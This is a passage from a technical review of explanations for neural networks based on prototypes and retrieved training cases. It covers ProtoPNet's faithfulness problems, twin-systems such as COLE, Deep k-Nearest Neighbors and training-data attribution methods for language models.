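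In one test, researchers gave the network a compressed photograph of a bird, which it classified correctly, and recorded the similarity score of the best-matching prototype. They then gave it the uncompressed original. The bird looked the same, but in their examples the score dropped sharply. The scores didn't all fall by the same proportion, and the best-matching prototypes often changed.

The accuracies indicate how much the networks relied on the artefacts.

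| Backbone | Ordinary training | Half the species compressed in training and testing | Same network, uncompressed test photographs | Random compression in training, uncompressed test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75% | 80.19% | 44.75% | 76.32% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58% | 82.14% | 46.12% | 77.70% |
| VGG-19 | 76.39% | 81.08% | 49.60% | 76.30% |

Compressing the photographs of half the species raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.7 points, probably because the network could use the compression artefacts to determine which half a bird belonged to. Without the artefacts, accuracy fell below 50 per cent. If the 100 species with uncompressed photographs were as easy to recognise as before, the two ResNets correctly classified only about one in ten photographs of the other 100 species.

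A user sees two crops of wings side by side with a high similarity score and concludes that the shape or colour of the wings produced it. The score correctly measures the distance between two vectors, but it does not show which properties of the crops brought those vectors close together. Here, one of those properties was compression, which the explanation does not reveal.

This problem can be reduced with much less loss of accuracy than the first. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with a probability of one half, whatever its species, so that the compression artefacts no longer carried information about the class. Accuracy on uncompressed photographs was then between 1.9 points lower and 0.6 points higher than with ordinary training (last column of the table). The similarities became steadier but still varied somewhat. Designers can use this remedy only against disturbances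 they have anticipated.

Hoffmann and colleagues call for caution but do not dispute that prototype explanations are generally useful. They consider the problem minor for birds, because people easily notice when the network matches a head to a stomach. They worry more about medical images, where a doctor might hope to learn about a disease from the network and would find a senseless match harder to recognise. They suspect that noise from MRI or ultrasound scanners would have similar effects, but did not test this.

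### Car prototypes in a bird classifier

A bird classifier can also work well with prototypes that have nothing to do with birds. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) studied ProtoViT, a part-prototype network with a transformer backbone. They replaced its bird prototypes with encodings of parts of car photographs and measured how well it still recognised the 200 bird species.

| Backbone | Bird prototypes | Prototypes from other bird species | Car prototypes |
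|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |

The network with the largest of these losses, 6.7 points, still recognised more than three quarters of the birds. The loss with CaiT-XXS-24 was only 1.5 points. In one explanation, the strongest evidence that a bird was a least auklet, a small seabird, was its eye's resemblance to a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of a possible 4 for similarity.

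Baniecki and Biecek deliberately put the car prototypes into these networks, with full access to the model, so prototypes chosen in ordinary training may be less arbitrary. Still, the result shows that good accuracy is no evidence that prototypes are meaningful, because a latent space can contain car parts that work almost as well as bird parts. Baniecki and Biecek add that people tend to find some resemblance in any pair of crops, so a user who approves of a match may only be confirming what they expected to see.

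### Which pixels produced the score

Even a sensible-looking crop may not contain the pixels that caused the match. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 by 7 similarity map as if each latent patch described only the pixels in the same place, but a patch usually depends on many more pixels.

The pixels that can affect a latent patch form its receptive field. A first layer with a 3 by 3 filter combines each pixel with its eight neighbours, which gives a receptive field of 3 by 3 pixels. A second such layer extends the field to 5 by 5. The field grows faster as the backbone shrinks the grid. In a 7 by 7 grid over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so each further layer with a 3 by 3 filter widens the field by 64 pixels. Four such layers add 256 pixels, more than the width of the photograph.

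Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues state in *Keep the Faith* (2023) that in ProtoPNet's usual backbones, each latent patch's receptive field is the whole photograph. A change in a corner of the background can therefore alter the similarity at a bird's head, although distant pixels may matter much less than nearby ones. BagNet avoids such distant influence by limiting each patch's receptive field to 33 by 33 pixels.

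Wolf and colleagues also prove that an enlarged map can highlight entirely the wrong part of the image. Their counterexample is a two-layer network with an input of 3 by 3 pixels. Each filter copies the value diagonally above and to the left, and the second layer also skips every other position, which leaves an output of 2 by 2. If only the top left pixel is on, the first layer moves its value to the centre and the second moves it to the bottom right of the output. The enlarged map then highlights the bottom right of the image, although the top left pixel alone caused the response. The proof rules out a general guarantee, but because the network is contrived, it does not show how far off the crops of a trained ProtoPNet are.

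### Sensitivity and completeness

To judge the maps more systematically, Wolf and colleagues use axioms from earlier research on heatmaps. They call an explanation faithful only if it satisfies all of them, which is stricter than treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg prefer. *Sensitivity* requires a pixel to have a nonzero contribution if changing it changes the output. *Completeness* requires the contributions to add up to the difference in output between two inputs. If a score is 2 for a blank image and 5 for a photograph, the pixel contributions must add up to 3, so the head might contribute 2.5, the wing 1 and the background −0.5. *Dummy* requires any pixel that has no effect on the output to have a contribution of zero.

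ProtoPNet's pictures violate all three axioms. They violate completeness because the network uses only the best of the 49 similarities while the map colours all 49, so the colours do not add up to the score. They can also violate the dummy axiom, as in the counterexample, where the highlighted pixels had no effect. Cropping to the top 5 per cent of the map violates sensitivity because it hides pixels that had some influence.

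Showing a crop around pixels that had no effect is a more serious failure than leaving out weak influences. The crop is wrong, whereas any short explanation has to leave out weak influences, and a user who knows this loses little. Wolf and colleagues object only to the logarithm that ProtoPNet applies to the distances before the last layer, not to the last layer itself, whose weighted sum satisfies the axioms.

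Their repair, ProtoPFaith, drops the logarithm and calculates Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games and satisfy all the axioms. If $P$ is the set of all pixels and $f(S)$ is the output when only the pixels in $S$ keep their values and a neutral value replaces the rest, the contribution of pixel $i$ is

$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq P\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big)$$

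A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that pixel, taken over every possible order of adding the pixels one at a time. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the output is 0 with neither, 1 with only the first, 2 with only the second, and 5 with both. The first pixel adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2. The second pixel adds 2 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 3. The two values sum to the full output of 5. A photograph has about 50,000 pixels, which can be added in far too many orders to try them all, so ProtoPFaith approximates the values.

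Wolf and colleagues compared ProtoPNet's maps with Shapley maps on the training images that the prototypes came from. The distance between a prototype and its own image is zero, and removing important pixels should increase it. They removed the pixels that each map ranked highest. The map's score was the starting distance minus the distance after removal, so lower is better. For birds, ProtoPNet's maps scored −0.0004 and the Shapley maps −3.72. The scores were −0.0018 and −1.85 for dogs, and −0.0014 and −8.82 for chest X-rays with and without pneumonia.

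The Shapley maps were more than a thousand times better by this measure. The test favours them somewhat, since Shapley values are defined by what happens when pixels lose their original values. Removing pixels also produces images unlike any the network has seen, which Nauta and Seifert mention as an objection to deletion tests in general. Still, ProtoPNet's scores are close to zero, so deleting the pixels it highlighted hardly affected the match.

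The better maps are harder to use because they spread over the bird's head and body and large parts of the background, leaving no small crop to cut out. On the X-rays, the prototypes covered general anatomy such as the heart and spine. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the prototypes encode most of the image. If so, the familiar picture of a matching head or wing is clear partly because it leaves out much of what produced the score.

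### Locating a match more accurately

Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), by Gautam and colleagues, is another fix. It passes the similarity score back through the backbone to give each pixel a share. Nauta and Seifert describe two tests. In one, PRP's designers started with a random image and added the pixels ranked most relevant to a prototype. The similarity rose faster with PRP's ranking than with ProtoPNet's. In the other, a separate group removed pixels in order of relevance, and the similarity fell faster with PRP for both ProtoPNet and ProtoTree.

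A later test was less favourable to PRP. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, drew a box around the top 5 per cent of PRP's values and added slight noise to everything outside it. If the box contained all the pixels that mattered, the match should have stayed the same. PRP did best on PIP-Net. The location of the best match moved more on ProtoPNet, which suggests that its prototypes depend on wider regions than the boxes covered. PRP did worst on ProtoPool, a design in which the species share about 200 prototypes. PRP therefore seems to work best on networks whose backbone already keeps the parts of an image apart, where it is least needed.

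*ProtoMask* (Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of the problem by cropping the photograph before the backbone processes it. A separate segmentation network, SAM2, finds regions such as a wing or a whole bird. ProtoMask crops the photograph around each region, making 11 crops from a bird photograph, and encodes each crop as a single vector. Pixels outside a crop cannot affect its match, whatever the size of the receptive field.

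ProtoMask was 73.0 per cent accurate on birds, compared with 68.6 per cent for a ProtoPNet trained under similar conditions on photographs cropped to the bird. Neither network had been tuned for high accuracy. With a different segmentation method, ProtoMask reached only 60.1 per cent, so its accuracy depends heavily on how well another neural network divides the image. ProtoMask also has to run the backbone once for each crop, and it still needs PRP to find the relevant pixels within a crop.

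PRP and the Shapley maps are themselves post-hoc methods. ProtoPNet's scores and weights need no such method, but accurate pictures of its matches do.

### How many matches guarantee the prediction

Chen and colleagues' woodpecker illustration showed three matches, which supplied 52 per cent of the points for the correct species. Researchers can determine exactly whether three matches, or ten, are enough to rule out every other species by using an abductive latent explanation, which is a set of facts about an image's latent patches that guarantees the prediction. Any image for which the same facts hold must get the same class, whatever its other similarities are.

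The simplest kind lists the highest similarities in order. Any similarity left off the list can be no higher than the lowest one on it and, in ProtoPNet, no lower than zero. Suppose a network has two sparrow prototypes and two wren prototypes, each with a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other. For one photograph, the sparrow prototypes have similarities of 5 and 3, and the wren prototypes 2 and 1.

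Listing only the similarity of 5 does not guarantee the prediction, because the sparrow's logit could be as low as 5 while both wren prototypes also have similarities of 5, giving the wren 10. Adding the similarity of 3 shows that the sparrow's logit is 8 and limits each wren prototype to 3, so the wren can reach at most 6. These two similarities therefore make the explanation complete. For a real network, a program adds one prototype at a time until no other class can win.

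A second kind of explanation lists only some of the distances between patches and prototypes, and uses geometry to work out what range the others must fall in. For example, if a patch is at a distance of 1 from prototype A, and A is at a distance of 10 from prototype B, the patch must be between 9 and 11 from B. In ProtoPNet, the patch's similarity to B is then at most about 0.01, so the explanation can leave B out.

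*Beyond L2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from ProtoPNet's distances to other measures of similarity and compared five designs on CUB-200-2011. The table gives the size of the explanations that list the highest similarities. TesNet compares vectors by direction instead of distance, and the Gaussian network represents each prototype as a probability distribution.

| Design | Accuracy | Prototypes needed, on average | Standard deviation |
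|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 | 218 |
| Gaussian network | 81.4% | 95 | 211 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 | 44 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 | 156 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 | 38 |

A ProtoPNet explanation usually shows at most the ten prototypes of the predicted species, but guaranteeing the prediction takes 314 on average. PIP-Net needs far fewer, mainly because most of its weights are zero and none are negative. ProtoPool needs 67, which is about 30 per cent of its prototypes. For PIP-Net, TesNet and the Gaussian network, the standard deviation is about twice the average or more, so some photographs must need much longer lists than most.

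The ranking also depends on the dataset. For 102 kinds of flowers, TesNet needed 295 prototypes, more than ProtoPNet's 199. PIP-Net needed 135, or 103 with a method that starts from the predicted class's non-zero weights. For cat and dog breeds, this method reduced PIP-Net's count to 30, compared with 99 for ProtoPNet.

Explanations that use geometry were usually longer than lists of the highest similarities. TesNet on flowers was an exception, where the geometric explanation had 187 pairs of patches and prototypes on average and the list had 295 prototypes. For a ProtoPNet on birds, the more precise geometric version needed 1,349 pairs and took about 41 minutes per photograph, compared with one second for listing the highest similarities. For TesNet and the Gaussian network, the geometric methods ran out of time on the bird photographs.

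The lists are this long partly because a guarantee has to cover the worst case. In the sparrow example, it had to allow for two wren prototypes with similarities of 3 when the real values were 2 and 1. Real photographs may never produce the combinations that make a list of 314 necessary, and the prediction may in practice depend on far fewer matches. Removing superfluous prototypes after training would also shorten the lists. But the few matches usually displayed come with no guarantee, and a list long enough to provide one is too long to read.

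The guarantee also concerns only vectors, so it would still hold if the pictures showed the wrong pixels or the prototypes came from images of cars.

### Consistency and stability

People can judge a few matches by eye, but not thousands. In 2023, Huang and colleagues proposed two scores that use labels for the parts of a bird instead. According to *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026), *consistency* measures whether a prototype matches the same labelled part in different test photographs of its species, and *stability* measures whether it still matches that part after someone adds random noise to the photograph. Consistency falls if a prototype matches the beak in one photograph and the tail in another, while stability falls if making a photograph slightly grainy moves the match from the beak to the tail.

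Carretero and colleagues used these scores to test their own network, OPAL, which fixes its prototypes before training. Each species gets five prototypes, and each prototype is an axis of the latent space, perpendicular to all the others. OPAL divides a total of 1 among the prototypes at every grid position, so one position cannot strongly support several of them. OPAL reached 85.6 per cent accuracy on birds, compared with 84.2 per cent for the plain ConvNeXt network it builds on. As in PIP-Net, the training patches in its explanations are only illustrations.

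| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPShare | 9.9 | 58.8 |
| ProtoTree | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |

ProtoPShare is a version of ProtoPNet that merges similar prototypes. ProtoPNet's low consistency fits the results of Hoffmann and colleagues, but these scores come from ordinary photographs and random noise, with no attempt to mislead the network. PIP-Net's high stability is expected, because its training rewards it for treating two altered versions of a photograph alike. LucidPPN has the highest consistency, but it learns its parts with the help of a separate network that finds them. Some of the figures come from earlier publications and others from new runs, so small differences mean little.

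One of Carretero and colleagues' experiments shows why accuracy cannot replace these scores. They removed both the competition between prototypes and the rule that only the best position counts for each prototype. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, from 85.6 to 85.0 per cent, but consistency fell from 50.5 to 40.3 and stability from 75.9 to 65.1.

Schlinge and colleagues compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on four datasets, using the same backbone for all three. Every network scored low on their version of the consistency score, with PIP-Net slightly ahead. A prototype often seemed to represent one clear part in a single photograph but several parts across the test set. Nauta and colleagues' purity score for PIP-Net had been much more favourable, but it covers only the ten photographs that match a prototype best. The crops that designers choose to illustrate a prototype are usually among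 those best matches, so they can make the prototype look more uniform than it is.

In the same comparison, ProtoPool's prototypes overlapped most with the background and ProtoPNet's least, probably because different species can easily share prototypes of sky and leaves. ProtoPNet's pruning step, meant to remove background prototypes, deleted about 108 of 2,000 but left the overlap with the background almost unchanged. Accuracy fell from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent, which is within the variation between runs.

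The results of Schlinge and colleagues may be too pessimistic. Their networks were roughly 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the original versions, and their PIP-Net used a 7 by 7 grid instead of a 28 by 28 one, which makes neighbouring parts harder to separate.

Both scores depend on knowing where a match is. Carretero and colleagues locate it by scaling the best grid position up to the size of the photograph, while Schlinge and colleagues use PRP. A high consistency score therefore means that the marked region keeps falling on the same part, but it does not prove that the pixels there produced the match.

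Calculating the scores also requires photographs with labelled parts, which are rare. Of the five datasets that Carretero and colleagues used to compare accuracy, only CUB-200-2011 has part labels. To check a medical imaging network this way, doctors would first have to label the parts of many scans. For a poorly understood disease, they might not know which parts to label.

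## Twin-systems: training cases retrieved to explain a fixed network

Twin-systems are the post-hoc counterpart of the networks described so far. They retrieve training cases to explain a trained network without changing it. In the house-price example, a network would predict the price of the new house, and the retrieval system would find past sales to explain the prediction. Those sales are a useful explanation only if they resemble the new house in the features that affected the prediction, so most research on twin-systems is about how to measure similarity.

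### The five-part definition

Keane and Kenny define a twin-system by five conditions:

- It combines a neural network with a case-based technique, usually *k*-nearest neighbours, because the task requires both accuracy and explanations.
- The two run side by side as separate modules.
- Both use the same dataset.
- A description of what the network has learned, usually a set of feature weights, goes into the retrieval step.
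- The network makes the predictions, and the case-based module explains them.

The last condition excludes many systems that combine the same two techniques. In some, a network supplies features or weights to a case-based module, which makes the predictions. In others, both modules predict, as in several systems for forecasting sea temperatures, oil spills and red tides. ProtoPNet and Li and colleagues' network are not twin-systems either, because they have no separate case-based module.

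Keane and colleagues later widened the fourth condition. The description can now be a record of the network's predictions instead of feature weights, and the case-based module can adapt a case as well as retrieve one. Explanations can therefore show how an input would have to change to get a different prediction. The original twin-systems retrieve real training cases that support the network's prediction.

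### Four ways to weight the features

The oldest of the main methods, sensitivity, gives each input feature one weight for the whole dataset. It sets the feature to zero in every training case and measures how much the network's prediction changes on average:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\lvert P(x) - P_{-i}(x)\rvert$$

Here $P(x)$ is the normal prediction for a training case $x$, $P_{-i}(x)$ is the prediction with feature $i$ set to zero, and $n$ is the number of training cases. If removing the distance to the city centre changes the predicted price by €60,000 on average, and removing the number of rooms changes it by €10,000, distance gets six times the weight. These weights are called global, and they cannot reflect that an extra room may matter more in a small flat than in a villa. Setting a feature to zero can also produce impossible inputs, such as a house without rooms.

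Local methods calculate separate feature weights for each query, the new input that needs an explanation. In a method proposed in 2005, Nugent and Cunningham varied the query's features at random, ran the network on the variants, and fitted a linear model to the results. They used the model's coefficients as the weights for retrieval. If a network's output is the square of a feature, for example, the coefficient is about 2 when the feature is near 1 and about 10 when it is near 5.

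Caruana and colleagues used a different method in 1999 with a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. They compared patients by the activations of the network's hidden layer, the numbers it computes between input and output, and retrieved the nearest patients. This method uses features the network learned for the task. But it treats all activations alike, even though the output layer may give one a large weight and another a weight near zero.

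Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, correct for this by comparing contributions. In the simplest version of their method, COLE, the contribution of feature $i$ is its activation multiplied by its weight for the predicted class:

$$c_i = w_i x_i$$

Suppose a network has two features, with weights of 3 and 0.1 for the predicted class. The query's activations are (2, 1), and there are two training cases to choose from.

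| | Activations | Distance from query | Contributions | Distance from query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | (2, 1) | | (6, 0.1) | |
| Case A | (2, 5) | 4 | (6, 0.5) | 0.4 |
| Case B | (1, 1) | 1 | (3, 0.1) | 3 |

Comparing plain activations retrieves case B, while comparing contributions retrieves case A. The first feature supplies 6 of the 6.1 points in the query's class score, and case A matches the query exactly on that feature. Case B has only half as much of it and scores 3.1. Case B looks closer on plain activations because it matches the query on the second feature, which hardly affects the score. Case A therefore better illustrates why the network gave the query this class.

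COLE calculates each training case's contributions using the weights of the class that the network predicts for that case. Suppose a rival class had weights of 0 and 2. Case A would score 10 for the rival and 6.5 for the query's class, so the network would assign it to the rival. Its contributions would then be (0, 10), far from the query's, and COLE would retrieve case B instead. The neighbours therefore tend to be cases that the network assigns to the same class as the query.

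The multiplication works only when a single layer of weights connects the features to the class scores. For networks with more layers in between, and for input features such as floor area, Kenny and Keane estimate the contributions with methods originally used to make heatmaps. One of them, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activations with those for a reference input and traces the difference in output back to the features. The choice of cases then depends on how accurately a second post-hoc method estimates the contributions.

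### The comparative tests of 2019

Kenny and Keane compared seven weighting methods by how often a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier predicted the same class as the network. A score of 1 means the two agreed on every test item. The first experiment used small networks with one hidden layer on seven tabular datasets, such as census records and positions from the game Connect-4. Kenny and Keane chose datasets on which unweighted nearest neighbours did relatively badly, so that good weights would make a difference.

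They also removed every training case that the network misclassified. Otherwise, retrieving the right case could still count as a disagreement, because the case's recorded label differed from the network's prediction. Leaving these cases in lowered agreement overall but hardly changed the ranking of the methods.

| Dataset | Unweighted | Sensitivity | Local linear | COLE with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
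| Connect-4 | 0.812 | 0.849 | 0.834 | 1.000 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.988 | 0.985 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Nursery | 0.790 | 0.966 | 0.878 | 1.000 |
| Adult census | 0.987 | 0.982 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
| Credit default | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Bank marketing | 0.936 | 0.964 | 0.934 | 0.967 |
| Breast cancer | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| Average | 0.911 | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.990 |

COLE also did well with two other ways of estimating contributions, integrated gradients (0.987) and layer-wise relevance propagation (0.979). Another global method, which changes each feature by 20 per cent instead of removing it, averaged 0.949. The local linear method did worse on average than the global ones, so calculating weights separately for each query does not guarantee good weights. On the thyroid data, retrieval weighted by either sensitivity or the local linear method agreed with the network slightly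 less often than unweighted retrieval did.

The second experiment used image networks. Here the unweighted version compared activations in a hidden layer, much as Caruana and colleagues had done.

| Images | Features | Plain activations | COLE with DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 128 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 128 | 0.952 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.811 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.783 | 1.000 |
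| CIFAR-10, features from a 572-layer network | 1,000 | 0.705 | 0.984 |

Agreement with plain activations fell as the task and the network became more complex, but agreement with COLE stayed above 0.98. In the last test, the large network only extracted features, and the researchers trained a small network to choose the class from those features.

COLE's perfect scores in the first table are all for datasets with more than two classes. Kenny and Keane suggest that the extra weights in the output layer of such networks help to separate the classes. A simpler reason may be that COLE uses the network's prediction to choose the weights. Suppose two classes have weights (3, 0.1) and (0.1, 3), and two inputs have almost identical activations, (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01). The network assigns the inputs to different classes, so their contributions are (3.03, 0.1) and (0.1, 3.03). The weighting increases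 the distance between them from 0.014 to 4.14. The prediction that the retrieved cases are supposed to match therefore already has a strong influence on which cases are retrieved.

The image networks also had more than two classes, so the same hint was present there. It was absent from the four two-class datasets, where the network had a single output and COLE always calculated contributions to that output. On those four, COLE with DeepLIFT averaged 0.983 and unweighted retrieval averaged 0.947, a much smaller improvement than on the image datasets.

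### Agreement for different reasons

Frequent disagreement would be a clear sign that the retrieved cases misdescribe the network. If the network labels an input "6" but most of its neighbours are 0s, they can hardly explain that choice. High agreement rules out such failures, and when it holds over many varied inputs, it suggests that retrieval depends on much the same features as the network. Keane and colleagues take high agreement as credible evidence that the case-based module has captured how the network makes decisions.

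Agreement between the retrieved cases and the network's predictions cannot prove that the cases reflect the network's reasons. A program could take the network's prediction and pick a random training case with that label. Its cases would always agree with the network, but they would not show how the network distinguishes between images of the same class. In the terms introduced earlier, agreement measures behavioural faithfulness, but a user who reads the cases as reasons needs explanatory faithfulness.

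Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, compared a network with a case-based model on an electricity-market bidding task. The case-based model scores each action by its returns in past cases, giving more weight to relevant cases. The two models chose the same one of three bidding strategies for 95.9 per cent of the inputs. But for the most aggressive strategy, the network's scores had a correlation of only 0.112 with the support that the case-based model found in past cases. The comparison did not use a COLE twin, so it does not measure how well COLE would do, but it shows that two models can usually make the same choice even when their scores for a strategy are only weakly related.

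Yan and colleagues also propose a way to divide a score among the training cases. They take the features a network has learned and fit a linear model that predicts the return of each action. Its prediction is always a weighted sum of the returns in the training data. Suppose there is one feature and two past cases. The feature is 1 in the first case, which had a return of 10, and 2 in the second, which had a return of 25. The best-fitting line through zero has a slope of (1 × 10 + 2 × 25) / (1² + 2²) = 12, so a query with a value of 3 gets a score of 36. The first case has a weight of 1 × 3 / 5 = 0.6 and contributes 6 points, and the second has a weight of 2 × 3 / 5 = 1.2 and contributes 30.

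This is more precise than a list of neighbours, since the contributions add up to the score. But the score is the fitted model's, not the network's. Yan and colleagues prove that the fitted model and the network choose the same action when the fitted model's best action outscores its second-best by more than twice the largest difference between the two models' scores. That condition held for 95.5 per cent of the bidding inputs and 79.9 per cent of the inputs in a test on credit defaults.

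The coefficients can also be negative, in which case a good past result counts against an action. At least one coefficient was negative for each of the 250 bidding inputs the researchers examined, so they could not read the coefficients as degrees of relevance. Even a method that gets the total support for each action right may credit the wrong cases. In an artificial task where the researchers knew the correct contributions, the totals correlated with the correct ones at 0.996, but the contributions of individual cases correlated at 0.600.

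### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors: cases that help to decide

A retrieved case that helps determine a prediction cannot misdescribe it in quite this way. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) keeps a trained network but replaces its final decision with a vote among training cases.

The method first runs the whole training set through the network and stores the activations at every layer. For a new input, it finds the 75 training cases with the most similar activations at each layer and collects their labels. For each possible class, it counts how many of these neighbours have a different label. This count is the class's nonconformity, which is low when the training data support the class.

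To decide whether a count is unusually high, the method uses a calibration set, 750 or 850 labelled images that played no part in training. The support for a class is the share of calibration images whose own nonconformity, for their correct label, is at least as high as the new input's:

$$p_j(x) = \frac{\lvert\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x,j)\}\rvert}{\lvert A\rvert}$$

Here $\alpha(x,j)$ is the nonconformity of input $x$ for class $j$, and $A$ is the set of nonconformity values for the calibration images. The prediction is the class with the highest $p_j$, and its credibility is that $p_j$. Its confidence is 1 minus the second-highest $p_j$.

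Suppose the four layers of a digit network give 300 neighbours in total, of which 270 are 3s and 30 are 8s. The nonconformity is 30 for "3" and 270 for "8". If 450 of 750 calibration images have a value of at least 30, and 15 have a value of at least 270, the support is 0.6 for "3" and 0.02 for "8". The prediction is "3", with a credibility of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.98. A strange image whose neighbours have many different labels might get 0.04 for "3" and 0.03 for "8". Its confidence would still be 0.97, but its credibility would be only 0.04, so the user could tell that the training data hardly support any answer.

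The change had little effect on accuracy, which went from 99.2 per cent for the network alone to 99.1 on MNIST, from 90.6 to 90.9 on photographs of house numbers, and from 93.4 to 93.6 on traffic signs. Credibility was also a better warning than the softmax probability when the input did not belong to any class. The digit network gave pictures of letters an average top probability of 33 per cent, but their average credibility was 6 per cent. Papernot and McDaniel also looked for test images with high credibility for a class other than the recorded one, and found several with wrong or ambiguous labels.

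The method also resisted some deliberate manipulation. One attack cut the network's accuracy on house numbers to 4.7 per cent, but classifying by neighbours was still correct for 80.5 per cent of the altered images. Under another attack, it was correct for only 17.9 per cent. Papernot and McDaniel designed an attack to imitate the first-layer activations of a different class. It succeeded for 70.0 per cent of the house numbers, although the altered images often looked ambiguous to people as well.

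Neighbours can suggest what a network has learned from its training data. A widely used image network had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", an error that an earlier study had linked to his skin colour. Papernot and McDaniel retrieved the ten nearest training images from the basketball class. These images showed seven black and three white players, often with a ball in the air. Suspecting that the ball might matter, the researchers cropped it out of the photograph, and the prediction changed to "racket". The evidence that the ball mattered came from this change rather than from the neighbours, and it does not rule out skin colour as another cause.

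Deep k-Nearest Neighbors falls between post-hoc and built-in explanations. Designers can add it after training, and the network's weights stay fixed, as in a twin-system. But the retrieved cases determine the prediction, which departs from Keane and Kenny's division of labour. Keane and Kenny leave open whether it should count as a twin-system. The cases are a built-in explanation of the combined system's prediction, but they may not explain the original network's prediction, which can be different.

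A complete explanation is also long because, with 75 neighbours at each of four layers, it has to include 300 labels and the comparison with the calibration set. Showing a user only the three closest images would leave out most of the vote, just as showing a few matching crops leaves out much of a ProtoPNet's score.

### What a twin-system costs to run

Like other post-hoc methods, an ordinary twin-system does not reduce the network's accuracy. The designer does not have to choose a number of prototypes or tune extra loss terms. Any mistake in retrieval affects only the explanation.

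The drawback of a twin-system is that someone has to keep and search the training data. ProtoPNet needs only its prototypes and their crops after training, but a twin-system may need any of the training cases. If these are confidential, such as patients' scans, the owner may not be able to show or even keep them. Each new version of the network also requires recomputing the contributions for the whole dataset. On a 2019 laptop, this took Kenny and Keane about 40 seconds for the 67,557 Connect-4 positions and almost two hours for 60,000 CIFAR-10 images with 1,000 features each. After that, weighting a new query took less than 30 seconds, and searching the training cases took less than 0.05 seconds.

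The cases closest to the network's calculation may not be the clearest to a user. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, therefore changed how a COLE twin selects cases for digits in Kannada, an Indian script. Their method gives priority to training images that are close to the typical image of the predicted class in the areas that matter for that class. The selected cases were closer to the typical image than COLE's (an average distance of 4.14 against 5.55) but further from the query (6.87 against 4.92). They helped people who did not know the script notice errors. However, the only information about the query that the ranking formula uses is its predicted class, so the cases show what the class normally looks like but reveal little about why the network put this particular image in it.

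### Similar cases and influential cases

A retrieved case does not cause the output in the way a ProtoPNet prototype does. Deleting it from the case library would leave the prediction unchanged, and the explanation would use the next most similar case instead. The case may have influenced the network during training, but similarity does not measure how much. If the training set contains 500 nearly identical photographs of a gull, one of them may be the nearest neighbour of a new gull photograph, yet retraining without it would change almost nothing. A mislabelled photograph of a rare bird could have much more influence.

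The direct way to measure a training case's influence is to remove it, retrain the network and compare the outputs. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) write in *DATE-LM* that this takes too much computation to be feasible for large language models, and even approximate versions require hundreds of training runs. Gradient-based methods estimate the effect without retraining. A gradient lists how the model's error on one example would change with each of the model's weights. If the gradient is (1, −2) for a query and (3, 0.5) for a training case, their dot product is 3 − 1 = 2. Because this is positive, a small training step on the case would also reduce the error on the query.

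Recent work on language models has compared such influence estimates with similarity in the model's hidden layers, which is close to the method of Caruana and colleagues. Jiao and colleagues tested both on three tasks: selecting training data, finding unsafe training examples, and tracing facts to the texts that support them. No method was best on all three, and simple alternatives sometimes did as well as methods designed to estimate influence. In one test, they mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones. The influence methods became much less accurate when the harmless set included refusals of toxic requests, which resemble unsafe examples in style.

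Similarity-based methods are faster and need less storage than gradient-based ones. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) presents AirRep, a similarity-based method whose representations are optimised for estimating influence. It outperformed a leading gradient-based method that needs 48 times as much storage, and it was nearly 100 times as fast as gradient-based methods at query time. But distances in a representation optimised this way no longer show which cases are similar in the original model's representation.

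Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared how 12 methods rank the same training texts, using seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. The methods were based on gradients, the models' internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed moderately well. Agreement between types was low and depended strongly on the task but little on the model. The texts that a model represents as similar to a query are therefore often not the ones that gradient-based methods rank as influential.

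None of the 12 methods retrains the model, so the comparison does not establish which ranking is closer to the true influence. It also omits COLE, whose contributions might agree with gradients better than plain hidden states do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by claiming only similarity. It retrieves training texts with the same encoder the model uses for its predictions and presents them under the heading "Similarity not causation". On this reading, a retrieved text faithfully shows what the model represents as similar, but users who want to know which texts shaped the answer need a different method.

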